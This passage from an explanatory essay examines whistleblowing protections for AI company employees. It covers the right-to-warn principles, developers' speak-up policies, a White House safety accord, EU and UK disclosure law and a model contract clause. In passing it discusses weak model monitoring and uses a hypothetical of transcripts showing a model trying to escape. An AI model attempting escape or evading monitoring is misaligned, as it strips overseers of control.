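3. The company will let current and former employees raise concerns with those recipients and the public, as long as they protect trade secrets and other intellectual property. A clause covering everything non-public would need an exception for such concerns.
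4. The company will not retaliate against people who publicly share confidential information about risks after other processes have failed. This would require a further exception to the confidentiality clause, and a limit on the company's freedom to dismiss people at will.

The fourth principle goes furthest. Under the first principle, the engineer who found the missing allergies could tell a newspaper that the summariser isn't safe enough for hospitals. The fourth could also let the engineer publish the error rate from the developer's logs, or the email in which managers postponed the repair.

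The signatories accepted that staff should not release confidential information unnecessarily, and that once an adequate anonymous process exists for all three recipients, staff should use it first. Until then, staff should remain free to go public. A company that wants its staff to report internally first therefore has a reason to build a good process.

But the letter does not specify who decides whether a process is adequate, or how long a company has before it has "failed". Saunders, one of the signatories, counts trade secrets as a kind of confidential information, so the fourth principle, read literally, would let someone publish a trade secret if the warning required it. A company's lawyers would probably object to that first, with some justification.

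### What the companies have published

No major developer appears to have adopted all four principles. Until recently, outsiders could not read most companies' rules on raising concerns. In July 2025 the AI Whistleblower Initiative (AIWI) began a campaign to change this, with support from more than 35 signatories. According to the Whistleblowing International Network's *New Campaign Calls on AI Companies to Publish Their Whistleblowing Policies*, Anthropic, Google DeepMind, Meta, xAI and the French developer Mistral had not published their whistleblowing policies. OpenAI had published its policy after the controversy over its exit agreements. The Information reported that one unnamed company sent AIWI a cease-and-desist letter.

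Anthropic published part of its whistleblowing policy that December, but AIWI still counted four of six major developers with no public policy. Since January 2026, California has required large frontier developers to run an internal channel for anonymous reports, but they don't have to publish the policy that governs it.

| Company | Criticism of the company | Internal reporting and anonymity | Outside recipients | Retaliation |
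|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | Dropped non-disparagement from standard exit papers in 2024 | Several channels, including an anonymous line | Any public authority, without notice to OpenAI; the press only under EU conditions | Prohibited for good-faith reports |
| Anthropic | Promised in 2024 that non-disparagement clauses would not block safety concerns | Anonymous reports of breaches of its main safety policy | Safety criticism may be public; no known general permission to share confidential facts | Treats internal reports of breaches of that policy as protected |
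| Google DeepMind | No known public promise | Google's general channels | No known policy specific to AI | Prohibited by Google's code of conduct |
| Meta | Enforced a non-disparagement clause against Wynn-Williams | No whistleblowing policy published by December 2025 | No known policy specific to AI | Prohibited by its general code of conduct |
| xAI | No known public promise | No whistleblowing policy published by December 2025 | No known detailed policy | No known detailed policy |

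OpenAI's *Raising Concerns Policy* (2026) is the most detailed of these documents. It covers any good-faith concern that the company's models could harm customers, third parties or society, including concerns about misleading outputs or weak monitoring. An OpenAI engineer could therefore use it to report the missing allergies. Staff may also take concerns to any public authority, including Congress, without telling the company first.

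OpenAI has looser procedures for safety concerns than for misconduct reports. It aims to acknowledge a misconduct report within two business days and normally gives an update within 30 days, but it sets no deadline for safety concerns. The compliance team checks whether the right people are making the decision with enough information, but does not conduct a formal investigation. The team may send the concern to senior leaders or the board's Safety and Security Committee, or conclude that the appropriate people have already made a business decision.

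The two employees who warned about weak monitoring in 2026 might have gained little from this process. Senior executives had the authority to decide and had read the warning, so compliance could have closed the matter even if their decision was bad.

Transformer's *Can AI embrace whistleblowing?* criticised OpenAI's earlier policy because reports went through the legal team, which would also have to defend the company. The January 2026 version gives the compliance team the main role, but that team still works for OpenAI. The policy also lets staff report misconduct to the company's security investigators. Staff may be less willing to do so now that OpenAI's security team has reportedly asked three researchers to unlock their phones.

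OpenAI says it can't access metadata that would identify users of its anonymous line. This could well be true, but the letter's signatories wanted anonymity that outsiders could verify.

OpenAI's policy names no independent organisation that staff may approach, and it lists "media leaks" and "using non-approved communication channels" as examples of misconduct. When announcing the policy, OpenAI (2026) distinguished raising concerns from disclosing trade secrets, and justified the ban on disclosing trade secrets by citing the technology's importance to US national security. But the policy treats unauthorised disclosure of any confidential information as misconduct, including information that would be useless to a foreign government, such as an embarrassing email.

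Former employees also have less assurance than current staff. OpenAI's general definition of who the policy covers does not mention them, although an appendix for the EU does.

Anthropic's clearest promise is in its Responsible Scaling Policy, the company's main safety framework, which stated in October 2024 that no non-disparagement clause would stop people from raising safety concerns or revealing that the clause existed. This closely matches the letter's first principle, except for the part about vested equity. According to the Future of Life Institute's *Indicator Whistleblowing policies* (2025), Anthropic told the institute that its whistleblowing policy was private but that it expected to share more soon.

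The part of Anthropic's policy released in December 2025 describes internal reports about breaches of the scaling policy as legally protected. AIWI wanted to clarify which law this relied on and how far the policy covered contractors and research partners. Anthropic's *Voluntary Commitments* gives users a simpler option, an email address for safety issues. The hospital's doctors could use it if they had Anthropic's model.

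Google DeepMind has no public whistleblowing policy of its own and did not explain why, according to the Future of Life Institute's *Indicator Whistleblowing Policy Transparency* (2025). Google's code of conduct covers its extended workforce as well as employees, but a general code is probably better suited to reporting bribery than to raising concerns about a model release that is legal but dangerous.

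AIWI's ratings measure transparency, so a company could score well by publishing a weak policy, and an unpublished policy may still be generous. But job applicants can't compare an unpublished policy with a rival's, and a former employee who has lost access to the company's internal website may struggle to prove what the company promised.

### What the White House accord promises

On 29 September 2026, President Trump and leaders of Google, Anthropic, Meta, OpenAI, xAI and Nvidia signed a one-page commitment on the safety of the most capable models. webindia123's *Trump-Tech czars sign "morally binding" accord on super intelligence* (2026) quotes much of the document. Each company promises to monitor its models, give an internal team the power to check those controls, and work with an independent external auditor or evaluator. An independent committee of the board will receive reports from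 all of them and make sure the company fixes any problems.

The outside evaluator must assess whether the company's controls, monitoring and detection are "operating as intended". The companies do not promise a minimum level of access or a public report, so a developer could apparently comply by hiring an auditor whose findings only the board committee reads. The assessment also does not necessarily test whether the controls were adequate, because a badly designed monitoring system can still operate as intended.

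The published terms do not cover what employees may say, including to the evaluator, and do not mention confidentiality agreements or retaliation. Yet an evaluator often depends on employees to learn which records exist and which questions to ask.

Trump called the agreement "morally binding", which in practice means no court or agency can enforce it as a contract or a law. Duball reports in *White House, major AI developers reach 'morally binding' safety commitments* that the White House announced no enforcement mechanism. An employee dismissed for speaking to the company's auditor would need some other legal claim. Journalists, customers and investors could accuse the company of breaking its word, and a consumer protection agency might conceivably treat a broken public promise as deceptive, but the agreement's wording is vague enough to make that difficult.

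The signatories also wrote that it "may make sense" to turn these steps into law later. Dario Amodei of Anthropic and Mark Zuckerberg of Meta both called the accord a start. In *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition*, Basu (2026) contrasts Amodei's caution with the reaction of Trump's adviser David Sacks, who said the companies were "accepting responsibility" for safety.

### Whether employees should be able to go public

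The main argument for a right to go public is that insiders often see a danger first. The letter's signatories pointed out that companies hold non-public information about what their systems can do and how well their safeguards work, and have strong financial incentives to avoid oversight. In 2024, companies had only weak duties to share this information with governments. California and the EU have since added reporting duties, which weakens the argument somewhat, but those duties leave out many failures and rarely give the public much information.

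Many risks also arise without anyone breaking the law. In 2026 OpenAI's chief scientist said he wanted "to prevent a race into unmonitorability". Koch and his co-authors note that two days later OpenAI released GPT-6 Astra, which its own documentation describes as harder to monitor. An employee who considered the release reckless might have found no broken rule to report and no regulator with the power to stop it, but customers and legislators could still have used a warning.

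In that case the company itself told the public that a model was harder to monitor, and it evidently could do so without publishing the design that caused this.

Opponents of public disclosure also have good arguments. Leaked details can help rivals and attackers, and nobody can retrieve the information once it is online, even if the employee meant well.

Employees may also misjudge a danger because they see only part of the evidence. The more people who know a secret, the more likely it is that one of them will wrongly disclose it. If 20 people know about a vulnerability that should stay private, and each independently has a 5% chance of wrongly deciding to publish it, the chance that at least one does so is about 64% (1 − 0.95²⁰). The philosophers Nick Bostrom, Thomas Douglas and Anders Sandberg call this the unilateralist's curse. When any one person can act for the whole group, the least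 cautious person tends to decide what happens.

Selective leaks can mislead even if every document is real. Five transcripts of a model trying to escape indicate a much higher rate of attempts if they come from 50 tests than if they come from 50,000. The company can correct a false impression only by releasing more information or asking people to trust it. Companies also publish selectively, and they are usually better equipped to publicize their account.

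Staged disclosure reduces the risk of misjudgement by letting someone else check a concern before it becomes public. If the engineer has overlooked a later software update that restores the missing allergies, the developer can explain this without a scandal. But a company may use the delay to look for the person who raised the concern, or do nothing while patients remain at risk. A staged process therefore needs a deadline and an exception for emergencies.

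Redaction removes much of the security risk, since public warnings and reports to regulators seldom need source code or patients' notes. But an employee who isn't a security specialist may not recognise which details are sensitive. Even revealing which monitoring system missed an attack may help the next attacker.

An independent recipient could check the redactions, ask how many tests the company ran, and find out whether the other 19 people agree. Bullock's doubts about protecting disclosures to private safety groups still apply, but the company and its employees could address much of this concern by naming the recipient in advance and requiring secure systems, confidentiality and rules on conflicts of interest. Ideally, unlike METR, the recipient would not depend on developers for access.

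### When EU and UK law protects going public

European law already includes versions of these safeguards. The table compares the letter's fourth principle with Article 15 of the EU Whistleblower Directive and sections 43G and 43H of Britain's Employment Rights Act.

| Question | Letter's fourth principle | EU law | UK law |
|---|---|---|---|
| Must the worker report elsewhere first? | Yes, once an adequate process exists | Normally to an authority, which generally has three months to respond | Normally to the employer or a listed regulator; telling the employer can be enough |
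| When can the worker skip that step? | When no adequate process exists | When the public danger is imminent or obvious, or an authority is unlikely to help or a report to it would risk retaliation | When the worker reasonably fears retaliation, when there is no listed regulator and the employer is likely to hide evidence, or when the failure is exceptionally serious |
| How sure must the worker be? | The letter sets no standard | Reasonable grounds to believe the information is true | Reasonable belief that it is substantially true |
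| What other limits apply? | No unnecessary release of confidential information | The worker must reasonably believe the disclosure is necessary to reveal the breach | The worker must act reasonably and not for personal gain |

In Britain, an ignored internal warning does more to protect a worker who later goes public than it does in the EU. If the two OpenAI employees had worked in London, their emails to executives could have satisfied the requirement to report elsewhere before going public. They would still have had to show that their warning concerned a kind of failure the law covers, such as a danger to health or safety, and that going public was reasonable.

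A British tribunal would consider who received the information, how serious the failure was, whether it was continuing and what the employer had done about it. It would also consider whether the worker had followed the employer's procedure and whether the disclosure broke a duty of confidentiality to someone else, such as a patient. An engineer who gave a redacted summary to a specialist medical journalist would have a better case than one who posted the full logs on social media. The ban on personal gain could rule out selling the story.

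The EU appendix to OpenAI's policy could mislead employees about the conditions for protected public disclosure. It describes disclosure as potentially protected after someone has reported "internally and/or to a competent authority" without appropriate action. The Directive protects disclosure by this route only if the person has first reported to an authority. An engineer in Dublin who told only OpenAI and then called a newspaper might therefore lack the protection the appendix describes, though the appendix would be awkward for OpenAI if it dismissed the engineer.

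The letter's signatories had in mind releases that are lawful but dangerous. A researcher worried about such a release would probably have no protection in the EU, because the Directive covers only breaches of law. Britain's test is better suited to that situation.

### What happens if a company breaks its promise

A company can usually change its speak-up policy on its own, but a contract term binds both sides, so the company normally needs the employee's agreement to remove it. If the company breaks the term, the employee can claim damages or ask a court or arbitrator to enforce it.

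A policy can sometimes become part of an employment contract, but the employer may still be able to end it. In *Asmus v. Pacific Bell* (2000), managers sued a telephone company that had cancelled its written policy on job security. The California Supreme Court ruled that an employer could end a policy of indefinite duration after a reasonable time and with reasonable notice, if doing so did not interfere with benefits that employees had already earned. An AI company could probably end a promise to tolerate public warnings in the same way.

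What a former employee could do after a company breaks its promise depends largely on when they spoke:

- If they spoke while the promise was in force and the company then sued them, they could argue that they had reasonably relied on it. OpenAI's 2024 release of former staff from non-disparagement may be firmer still. Under California's Civil Code, a written release can end an obligation even if the other side gives nothing in return.
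- If the company excluded them from a tender offer, they would have to bring the case themselves. They would need to prove that the promise covered tender offers and that their criticism was the reason for the exclusion, and the company would hold most of the evidence.
- If the company withdrew the promise before they spoke, they would have little to enforce. They could go ahead and rely on whatever protection the law gave them.

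Exit agreements often state that they replace all earlier agreements, so an employee who signs one to receive severance pay could give up a right-to-warn commitment the company made earlier.

Policies still have some legal value. If OpenAI dismissed an employee for contacting a regulator without first telling the company, the employee could use its policy as evidence that the company knew this was allowed. A large developer could also include its promise in the safety framework it must publish under SB 53. The state could then probably fine the developer for breaking the promise, although the employee would still want a contract term as a basis for claiming compensation.

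### A model clause

A clause along these lines would put most of the letter's four principles into an employment contract:

> (a) During and after employment, the Employee may report a serious AI risk or incident to the Company's board, a public authority, a lawyer or [named independent body] without telling the Company. The Employee may also publicly criticise the Company's handling of AI risks. (b) The Employee may publish confidential facts about a risk if the Employee reasonably believes that serious harm is likely, and that either the Company has failed to respond adequately within 30 days of a report under (a) or the harm could occur sooner. (c) The Employee will not publish model weights, source code, personal data, methods of bypassing safeguards, or other confidential details unnecessary to the warning. (d) The Company will not penalise the Employee for a disclosure that this clause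 allows, try to identify an anonymous reporter, or cancel or restrict the sale of vested equity in response. (e) This clause overrides any conflicting agreement or policy. Only a later agreement that names this clause, and for which the Company pays separately, can change it.

Part (a) lets the engineer report the hospital fault to someone who can investigate it, even after resigning. Naming the independent body avoids disputes over which safety groups qualify. That body would need its own agreement to protect the information it receives. The second sentence overrides a non-disparagement clause, but confidential facts remain subject to the stricter test in part (b).

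Part (b) sets a deadline, which the letter's fourth principle lacks. The deadline is 30 days, the same time in which OpenAI normally promises an update on misconduct, and much shorter than the EU's usual three months. A company might reasonably ask for 60 or 90 days if a fault is hard to repair. The exception for urgent harm would then matter more, because a hospital can't wait three months to learn that its software omits penicillin allergies. An engineer who made an honest mistake would still be protected if the belief was reasonable.

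Part (c) protects the information most useful to thieves and attackers. Its final phrase could still lead to disputes between an employee and a company over how much detail a warning needs. The engineer could reduce that risk by asking the independent body to review the text first.

Part (d) covers dismissal, lawsuits, and the less visible threat of exclusion from a tender offer. It protects only disclosures that follow the clause, so the company could still act against someone who sold a model's design to a rival. The ban on identifying anonymous reporters could hinder a genuine leak investigation, so a company might want an exception when it has evidence of theft.

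Part (e) stops the company from withdrawing the promise through a new policy or hiding a waiver in its exit paperwork. An employee could still knowingly sell the right to speak, unless the law forbids such a deal. Requiring a separate payment would at least make the company state how much it is paying for the employee's silence.
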